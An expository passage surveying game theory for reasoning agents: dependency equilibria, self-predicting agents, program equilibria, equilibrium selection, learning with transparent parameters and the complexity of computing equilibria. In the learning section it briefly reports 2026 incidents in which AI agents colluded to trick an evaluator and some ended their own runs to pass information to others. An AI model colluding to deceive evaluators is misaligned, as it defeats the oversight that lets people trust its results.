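In *Dependency Equilibria* (a manuscript that shares its main title with the earlier paper), Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus show that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than she could guarantee herself with a definite action. They also show that if a pair of definite actions is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium, that pair is a dependency equilibrium too. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but bad equilibria are also possible. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently.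 If each is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, both expect 0 from either action, and this is also an equilibrium.

In larger games, the set of solutions has even more dimensions. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) gives a formula by Portakal and Sturmfels for games with typical payoffs. If *n* players have *d*₁, ..., *d*ₙ actions, the equilibrium equations remove *d*₁ + ... + *d*ₙ − *n* dimensions from the space of joint distributions. With two players who have three actions each, the equations remove four of the space's eight dimensions, leaving four. Some of the remaining solutions may contain negative numbers, which are not probabilities. By contrast, a typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies an intermediate concept, in which a graph specifies which players'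 choices may depend on each other.

Spohn denies that his players believe their actions cause each other. Their choices may instead have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues point out that the two criminals in the original prisoner's dilemma have had a long career together, which could have shaped how both of them think. *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria* keeps the players' actions causally independent but drops the assumption that their decisions are independent.

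This explains how the players' beliefs about each other could be true, but a causal theorist already accepts that common causes produce correlations. Anxiety causes people both to feel bad and to see therapists, but that correlation is no reason to avoid therapy. Spohn needs the further claim that a player's decision can maintain the dependence or break it. He argues for this with "reflexive" models, in which an agent's decision situation is one of the causes she considers. Eells had introduced such models, and Spohn uses them to defend taking one box from a causal point of view.

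### Actions of probability zero

Suppose Ann is certain that she will defect. In Spohn's theory she still needs a belief about what Bob would do if she cooperated, because that belief determines whether defecting is best. If she thinks he would cooperate with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s*, while defecting when Bob is certain to defect is worth 1. Any value of *s* up to 1/2 therefore supports her defection, and because she never cooperates, she never finds out whether her belief is right.

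Cooperators have the same problem. If Ann is certain that both will cooperate, she can think that Bob would cooperate with any probability up to 1/2 if she defected, and still have no reason to defect. Two pairs of identical players could therefore reach opposite outcomes because each pair relies on beliefs that it never tests. Spohn and colleagues find another case in a game where one player proposes how to divide $4 and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. The proposer can ask for $3 or offer an equal split. Offering the equal split is an equilibrium if she thinks that the other player would reject the greedy proposal with probability at least 1/3, a belief she doesn't test because she never makes that proposal.

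Spohn and colleagues also repair the definition another way, using *Popper measures*, which assign conditional probabilities directly, so that *p*(*b*|*a*) exists even when *a* has probability 0. They show that this is essentially equivalent to the limit definition. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter definition, under which some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria. Ann's belief is well defined under these repairs, but it can still be wrong.

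She could test it by occasionally cooperating at random. But if she tosses a private coin to decide when, her cooperation is no evidence about Bob's choice, even if he is her copy and tosses his own coin. She would find that he usually defects when her coin makes her cooperate. That is correct for random cooperation, but she wanted to know what he does when her *reasoning* leads her to cooperate. Learning from these trials would lead her to act as a causal theorist would.

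### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), studies Bayesian agents that avoid this certainty. Each agent has beliefs about whole "universes", which include its own strategy as well as everyone else's. It therefore predicts its own actions and, when it considers one, updates its beliefs about the other agents as if it had observed itself taking that action. In every universe, the agents choose independently given the history. An agent's action is evidence about the others' actions only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

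In one of the paper's examples, two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Their choices are dependent because each agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that both use the same deterministic strategy, and otherwise treats the two strategies as independent. If a strategy cooperates in the next round with probability *c*, the other agent cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)*c* given that this one cooperates, and (1 − α)*c* given that it defects. These probabilities differ by α, so with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is better when α is above 1/2.

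Suppose *c* is 1/2 at the start. Two agents that begin with α at 0.6 cooperate, and the match raises α to 0.75, so they keep cooperating. Two agents that begin at 0.4 defect in the first round, but their choices also match, which raises α to 0.57, so they cooperate from the second round on. If one begins at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, the first cooperates and the second defects. Both then know they are not copies and defect forever.

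The paper's *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium* requires two things. Each agent's strategy must be a best response to its own beliefs, including what its actions indicate about the others. Those beliefs must also assign probabilities to the course of play that are within ε of the true ones. For any ε above 0, the paper proves that play eventually reaches such an equilibrium, with probability greater than 1 − ε, under these conditions:

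- The game repeats forever, and every agent sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs.
- Each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the way all the agents really behave.
- The beliefs also satisfy a "grain of uncertainty". In the example, this follows from including, for every possible history, strategies that fit it and then cooperate forever, and others that fit it and then defect forever. The agent therefore never becomes completely certain of its next action.

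The paper obtains a grain of truth with a "Reflective Universal Inductor" instead of a reflective oracle. The inductor is an idealised predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor. Its prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The paper proves that such a prior always makes an agent's strategy at least somewhat informative about its environment. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, which in the example requires α to be above 1/2.

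The theorem guarantees that the agents correctly predict what happens, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose an agent that begins with α at 0.6 meets an unrelated program that always cooperates. The agent cooperates too, and each round makes it surer that it has met a copy. It could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting, but it never tries this. For such cases, the paper defines an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents' behaviour is optimal given their real similarities. The agents converge to that equilibrium only under additional conditions. If they see only part of what happens and have to learn their payoffs, the paper proves only a weaker result, in which their information may also be correlated.

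### Fourny's perfectly transparent equilibrium

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, replaces beliefs about untaken actions with the assumption that players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, including worlds where one of them chooses differently. So if Ann had cooperated, Bob would have predicted it. Fourny distinguishes this from evidential theory because it concerns what *would* have happened, not what Ann's choice indicates. He considers only pure strategies and games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

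His *perfectly transparent equilibrium* is the outcome, if any, that survives repeated elimination. Each round removes every outcome that gives any player less than the highest payoff she can guarantee herself with a definite action. The next round recalculates those guaranteed payoffs from the remaining outcomes, and the process continues until at most one outcome is left.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. This removes the two outcomes in which only one player defects, because the player who cooperates gets 0. With those outcomes gone, cooperating guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation. In games where all players have the same position, Fourny's equilibrium agrees with Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" (1983). Hofstadter argued that ideal reasoners in the same situation must reach the same answer, and should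 therefore choose the action that is best if they all take it.

Fourny's method also works when the players' positions differ. In one of his games, the only Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomizes gives them payoffs of 5 and 6, while his perfectly transparent equilibrium gives them 6 and 8. He proves that such an equilibrium is unique if it exists, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

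It doesn't always exist. Here is a version of the Battle of the Sexes with no ties:

| | Bob plays *a* | Bob plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays *a* | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays *b* | 1, 0 | 2, 3 |

*Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.*

Each player can guarantee 1 by playing *b*, which removes the two outcomes in which they play different actions. Now Ann can guarantee 3 by playing *a*, and Bob can guarantee 3 by playing *b*. Neither remaining outcome gives both players 3, so both are removed. Fourny's assumptions therefore cannot all hold in this game, even though it has two Nash equilibria in definite actions. He tested 12 million games with three actions per player, and about 9 million had a perfectly transparent equilibrium.

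The method therefore removes the freedom that Spohn's players have over their untested beliefs, but leaves about a quarter of those games without a solution. It also assumes that Bob's choice would have been different if Ann had chosen differently, which a causal theorist would deny.

### What could settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about facts. An experimenter could pair copies of a program, or people with similar backgrounds, and measure how much more often one cooperates when the other cooperates than when the other defects. If the difference were no more than 1/2, an evidential theorist with the payoffs used here would have no reason to cooperate. But a causal theorist could accept a difference of any size and still defect.

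Comparing earnings doesn't settle the dispute either. Agents who take one box earn more from good predictors, and cooperators earn more against their copies than defectors do against theirs. A causal theorist replies that the box's contents were fixed before either agent chose, with a million dollars for the one-boxer and nothing for the two-boxer.

If someone chooses a program and then makes two copies of it, her choice affects what both copies do, so causal theory, like evidential theory, recommends a program that cooperates with its copy. The theories disagree again if a copy can reconsider during the game. Causal theory then recommends defecting, because the copy can no longer influence the other one, while evidential theory still recommends cooperating.

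No theorem can settle whether Ann should hold her copy's choice fixed, because each theorem starts from a definition of the best choice. Nash's proof holds the other players' choices fixed. Spohn's results let predictions change with the action under consideration, and Fourny's require predictions to be correct even in worlds that never occur. Mathematics can show which equilibria follow from each definition and whether agents can reach them, but choosing between the definitions requires deciding what counts as a reason for acting.

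## Which fixed point is reached, and at what cost

Suppose two players agree on what makes a choice best and have a reliable way to predict each other. They may still not know what to do, because many games have several sets of predictions that would come true if both players expected them.

### Choosing between stag and hare

The stag hunt has three equilibria: both hunters hunt stag and get 4 each, both hunt hare and get 3 each, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and gets 3 on average. The mixed equilibrium is the least plausible, because a small error upsets it. A hunter should hunt stag if she thinks the other is 76% likely to do so, but hare if she thinks the chance is 74%. But consistency alone doesn't rule out the mixed equilibrium or favour stag over hare.

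In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium, as (stag, stag) does here. It is *risk-dominant* if it is the safer one when players are unsure which to expect. With two players and two actions, one can test for risk dominance by multiplying together what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter loses 1 by deviating from (stag, stag) and 3 by deviating from (hare, hare), so the products are 1 and 9, and (hare, hare) is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the better one against an opponent who tosses a coin, which here gives an average of 3 for hare and 2 for stag.

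Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for both players, but it gives a hunter a reason to hunt stag only if she expects the other to follow the same criterion. Risk dominance selects the less risky equilibrium, but it treats hunters as if they knew nothing about each other. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two conflict, but Harsanyi later dropped payoff dominance.

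Neither criterion helps in the Battle of the Sexes, because each equilibrium is better for one player, and when the payoffs are mirror images, the products are equal. Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people in such situations choose a *focal point*, an option that stands out for a reason both can recognise. In one of his informal experiments, two people each claimed part of $100 and received their claims only if the total was no more than $100. Any two claims that add up to $100 are an equilibrium, yet 36 of 40 people claimed exactly $50. Focal points depend on something outside the payoffs, such as a custom or a round number. They work well for people who notice the same things, but we have less reason to expect programs from different designers to do so.

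Harsanyi had also proposed the *tracing procedure*, a way to calculate which equilibrium players would reach from given initial beliefs. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, describe it as a gradual change from an easy game *G*₀ to the real game *G*. In *G*₀, each player best-responds to her initial belief. At time *t*, the players are in equilibrium in the game (1 − *t*)*G*₀ + *tG*, and at *t* = 1 they reach an equilibrium of *G*.

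Suppose each hunter initially thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *s*. If *s* is above 3/4, both start with stag, and their reason to stay with it strengthens as the weight on the real game grows. If *s* is below 3/4, both start with hare and stay there. The procedure therefore gives a definite answer for almost any initial belief, but in the stag hunt that answer depends entirely on the belief, so predicting the equilibrium still requires deciding which belief to start from.

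### The folk theorem for program games

Reading each other's programs makes the selection problem worse. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, but its program game has infinitely many. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved that a program game can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players can produce with independent strategies, as long as nobody gets less than her minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to. Every player submits the same program, which works as follows:

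1. It stores each player's part in the agreed strategies. For each player, it also stores how the others can hold her to her minimax payoff.
2. It compares the other players' programs with its own text.
3. If one of them differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.
4. If they are all the same, it plays its part in the agreed strategies.

A player who submits a different program gets at most her minimax payoff, so she has no reason to switch. No equilibrium can give her less than this, because she can always secure it with a program that ignores the others. The theorem resembles an older one for repeated games, in which players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here, the programs detect a deviation before anyone acts, so one round is enough.

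In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player's minimax payoff is 1. If Ann cooperates with probability *a* and Bob with probability *b*, her expected payoff is 1 − *a* + 2*b* and his is 1 − *b* + 2*a*. The table shows some possible agreements.

| Ann cooperates | Bob cooperates | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff | Program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | 1 | 1 | yes |
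| always | always | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 80% of the time | always | 2.2 | 1.6 | yes |
| 50% of the time | always | 2.5 | 1 | yes |
| 40% of the time | always | 2.6 | 0.8 | no, because Bob can get 1 by defecting |

Drawn on a graph, the possible payoff pairs fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5).

Suppose Ann submits the program for the third row, and Bob submits the mirror image, which would give him 2.2 and her 1.6. The programs' texts differ, so each treats the other player as a deviator, and both players get 1. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that if AI systems each follow an equilibrium that is slightly better for themselves, the result may be neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone.

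Some ways of reading a program reach only part of the region. Cooper and colleagues point out that Oesterheld's grounded programs, which simulate their opponents, cannot reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, even in two-player games.

### Adding a shared lottery

Tennenholtz's players act independently once their programs have read each other, which limits what they can achieve in games where they should take turns. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, use this example:

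| | Bob fights | Bob gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ann fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Ann gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

*Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.*

Each player can guarantee 2 by fighting. If both fight independently with probability *p*, each expects 10*p* − 8*p*², which is at most 3.125. If a fair coin decides who fights and who gives way, each expects 5.

Kalai and colleagues show how the players can toss this coin without trusting each other or a third party. Each player submits three things: a description of the lottery they want, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum decides the lottery. Suppose the lottery makes Ann fight and Bob give way when the fractional part is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If Ann submits 0.7 and Bob submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so Ann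 fights. If Bob chooses his number at random, the fractional part is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever number Ann picks, so she can't influence the result. If the descriptions differ, both players use their fallback actions, here fighting.

With this method, two players can reach any combination of payoffs that a lottery over outcomes could give them, provided each gets at least her minimax payoff. Both can also decline to commit and play the original game.

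Each player's commitment responds to the other player's commitment, not to the action that commitment produces. This avoids the contradictions that can arise when commitments respond to actions. For example, if two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices keeps both promises.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that with so many equilibria, players need a high degree of coordination. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but they probably will if they can talk, even though nothing they say is binding.

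Later theorems extend the range of possible agreements. Fortnow (2009), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows programs with loops and reduces payoffs the longer the programs run. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* covers agents that have private information about themselves and can commit to revealing it under certain conditions. Neither extension provides a way to choose among the possible agreements.

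### Who conditions on whom

Some equilibria favour the player whose choice the other takes as given. In the game of *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Ann goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's.*

There is an equilibrium in which only Ann swerves, one in which only Bob does, and a mixed one in which each swerves with probability 1/3 and they crash with probability 4/9.

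If Ann commits to going straight and Bob predicts this, his best response is to swerve, so she gets 5 and he gets 1. This holds even if she doesn't commit before he does, as long as his choice depends on a prediction of hers and hers doesn't depend on his. A program that always goes straight therefore gets 5 against any program that predicts it and best-responds, so the better predictor ends up worse off. But if both players submit the program that always goes straight, they crash and get nothing.

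The folk theorem allows a better outcome, in which both drivers swerve and get 3. Each submits a program that swerves if the other program is identical and otherwise goes straight. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, which deters a player who is still choosing. But if Bob has already submitted a program that always goes straight, Ann's program goes straight too, and they crash.

A similar struggle arises in the prisoner's dilemma. *My take on higher-order game theory*, a post from an online forum, describes an agent whose probability of cooperating is 51% of its opponent's. If the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, Ann uses this agent, and Bob cooperates with probability *b*, then Bob's expected payoff is 1 − *b* + 2(0.51*b*), or 1 + 0.02*b*. He does best by always cooperating, which gives him 1.02 and Ann 2.49. Ann gets almost all the gain from cooperation because only Bob adapts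 to the other's rule. If both use this agent, however, and Ann cooperates with probability *a*, then *a* = 0.51*b* and *b* = 0.51*a*. The only solution is 0 for both, so they always defect and get 1 each.

### Ranking agents by depth of prediction

Several people have tried to describe this struggle by ranking agents on what they predict about each other. According to Kalai and colleagues, Nigel Howard built an early hierarchy of this kind in 1971. At the lowest level of his "metagames", a player chooses an action, and at each higher level she chooses a rule for responding to the opponent's rules one level below. Kalai and colleagues think the model's complexity may explain why it found few applications.

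The forum post uses similar levels, which it calls orders:

- An agent of order 0 predicts nothing and chooses the action with the best worst case. In chicken, it swerves.
- An agent of order 1 predicts its opponent's action and best-responds to it.
- An agent of order 2 predicts how its opponent will *respond* to it, and chooses its own action accordingly. Against an agent of order 1 in chicken, it goes straight.

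The agent that matches 51% of its opponent's cooperation is of order 3. In the game of chicken, going beyond order 2 leads to a race to commit.

The ranking gives a clear answer when one agent reasons one level deeper than the other, because the deeper agent can take the other's way of responding as given. The outcome is less clear when both reason at the same level. If each agent tries to reason one level deeper than the other, neither can finish, as with Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider.

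For agents of the same order, the post looks for a fixed point at each level. Two order-3 agents, for example, start with consistent beliefs about which order-2 agents they will become. Each then becomes an order-2 agent drawn at random according to those beliefs, and the process repeats until only actions remain. Two best-responding order-1 agents reach a Nash equilibrium this way, as do two order-2 agents that simply optimise. The post promises a different order-2 agent that reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome against itself, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse, but doesn't construct it.

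This approach doesn't avoid the selection problem, because there may be several fixed points at every level. The post evaluates an agent by the worst of them, which gives a lower bound on its payoff but doesn't predict what will happen. The mathematics is also unfinished. Higher-order agents have to calculate fixed points themselves, and the post suggests that they may need a reflective oracle for this.

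### Cooperative oracles

A shared reflective oracle may select a bad equilibrium. A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle whose answers lead to an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those that reflective oracles allow. In the stag hunt, this requirement rules out the oracle that always answers "hare". In the prisoner's dilemma, it rules out mutual defection between two programs that each copy the other's action, but two best-responding agents defect whichever reflective oracle they use. In chicken, the requirement does not determine which driver should swerve.

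The idea also requires each agent to have a payoff function as well as a strategy, and the two need not be connected. In the common-cold example of Barasz and colleagues, one could assign the virus any payoffs without changing what it does. The virus has no interests, but an oracle that gave weight to those payoffs might sacrifice the patient's interests to increase them.

A proof that a good outcome exists might apply Kakutani's theorem to the players' strategies. The theorem would require each player's possible responses to form a convex set. Best responses do, but the responses of other programs that use an oracle may not.

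Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin, and Bob's program queries the oracle on whether the probability of heads is greater than 1/2. Because the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer yes with any probability *x*. If the answer is no, Bob makes move 3. If it is yes, his program repeats the query, and he makes move 1 after a second yes and move 2 after a no. The probabilities of moves 1, 2 and 3 are therefore *x*², *x*(1 − *x*) and 1 − *x*. Bob always makes move 3 when *x* is 0 and move 1 when *x* is 1. No oracle can produce an even mixture of these two outcomes, because the mixture never includes move 2, while every *x* strictly between 0 and 1 gives move 2 a positive probability. The set of distributions over Bob's moves that oracles can produce is therefore not convex.

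Reflective oracles still exist in such cases, because their existence proof works with the oracle's answers rather than the players' strategies. But no general method is known for starting from a good outcome and finding an oracle that produces it. One method works if each player's strategy changes continuously with the others', but a best-responding player in matching pennies switches abruptly when the opponent's probability of playing heads crosses 1/2. The problem doesn't arise for Fallenstein and colleagues' agents, because every Nash equilibrium has a matching oracle.

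### Learning with visible parameters

Players might also reach an equilibrium by adjusting their programs gradually. Duclaux and colleagues note that the existence of cooperative equilibria does not explain what leads agents to them. They cite 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. By contrast, Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning methods tend to end in mutual defection in experiments with repeated games and program games.

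Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study when learning leads to cooperation instead. Each player chooses a number θ, called a parameter, rather than a program. A player with parameter θ₁ cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where θ₂ is the other player's parameter and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. Each player repeatedly adjusts its parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

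Suppose both parameters are near 0, so that both players cooperate about half the time. If Ann raises hers slightly, her own probability of cooperating rises, and Bob's rises γ times as much. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, her cooperation costs her 1 and his is worth 2 to her, so raising the parameter pays if 2γ is greater than 1. In general, learning from this starting point moves towards cooperation when γ exceeds

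γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from defecting alone and *S* from cooperating alone. (The formula assumes that the denominator is positive.)

The threshold, γ*, is closely related to risk dominance. It is above 0 exactly when defecting, or hunting hare, is the better action against an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability. In a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, γ* is 1/2, so learners who ignore each other's parameters move towards hare. Todorov and colleagues use a less risky stag hunt, with a threshold of 0. For their prisoner's dilemma, in which *R*, *S*, *T* and *P* are 3, 0, 5 and 1, the threshold is 3/7. They simulated learning in four games at 100 values of γ, with 20 random starting points for each value. In each game, the outcome changed from defection to cooperation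 near the predicted threshold.

Moving towards cooperation doesn't guarantee that the players end in an equilibrium. In the simulations, parameters could range from −5 to 5. Both players choosing 5 is an equilibrium of their prisoner's dilemma when γ is 1.5, but not when it is 0.7, which is still above the threshold. At 0.7, if one player switches to −5, her probability of cooperating falls to about 18%, while the other's falls only to about 82%, so her expected payoff rises from 3 to about 3.9. Learning in small steps can miss this gain because it appears only after a large change.

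Todorov and colleagues set the coupling themselves in these experiments, but they also let players learn it using a small neural network. Players who began with strong coupling reached high payoffs, but those who began with none did not reliably learn it. This suggests that transparency can help learners cooperate if their behaviour already depends on each other's parameters, but that they may not develop this dependence by themselves. The model assumes that players see each other's parameters perfectly, and the experiments cover only symmetric two-player games.

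### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not provide a fast way to find one, which may be a serious obstacle in large games. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and separately Chen, Deng and Teng, showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, even with two players.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Goldberg and colleagues define it through a problem called End of the Line, which uses a network of 2ⁿ points connected by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program computes which points come immediately before and after any given point. You start at a point with an arrow out but none in. The path from there can't go on forever or loop back on itself, so it must end. The task is to find that end, or an end of any other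 path.

Following the path always works, but it may take too long. If *n* is 100, the network has about 10³⁰ points, and at a billion steps a second the search could take 40 trillion years. PPAD is the class of problems that can be quickly converted into this one. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly converted into it. Finding Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

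Approximate equilibria can be easier to find than exact ones. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing her strategy. With three or more players, every exact equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full, so the PPAD-completeness result for such games concerns approximate equilibria, and finding exact ones can be harder still. In two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that for any fixed ε, some ε-equilibrium uses a number of actions that grows only with the logarithm of the number available. Searching through all such strategies takes much less than exponential time, but it is still slow in large games. If ε has to shrink as the game grows, the problem can remain PPAD-complete.

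An approximate equilibrium may also be far from any exact one. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which two AI agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7. Both receive the lower of the two qualities, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose lower, or 2 each if they chose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 9. Either could get 10 by switching to 6, so (7, 7) is an ε-equilibrium with ε equal to 1. Undercutting by one also gains 1 when both choose any lower quality above 0, and the only exact equilibrium is (0, 0), where each gets 2. Players who ignore gains of 1 can therefore get 9 each instead of 2.

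Finding the *best* equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, including those in PPAD. Nash's theorem guarantees that some equilibrium exists, but not that one exists with a total payoff of at least 100, for example. Someone who has found a good equilibrium may still be unable to tell whether a better one exists.

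Finding the equilibrium that a particular selection rule picks can be even harder than finding any equilibrium. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the one selected by the tracing procedure is *PSPACE-complete*, even for two players. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP. The tracing procedure corresponds to finding the end of one particular path in the network, not just any end. You can quickly check that a point is an end, but there is no obvious quick way to check that it belongs to the right path. The procedure was meant to explain how players settle on a single equilibrium, so this result makes it a less believable account of how they play large games.

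These results concern the hardest cases. A person can list the equilibria of the stag hunt in a few minutes, and fast methods exist for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that with two players, computing an equilibrium is easier in a repeated game than in a single one, because repeated games have so many equilibria by the folk theorem.
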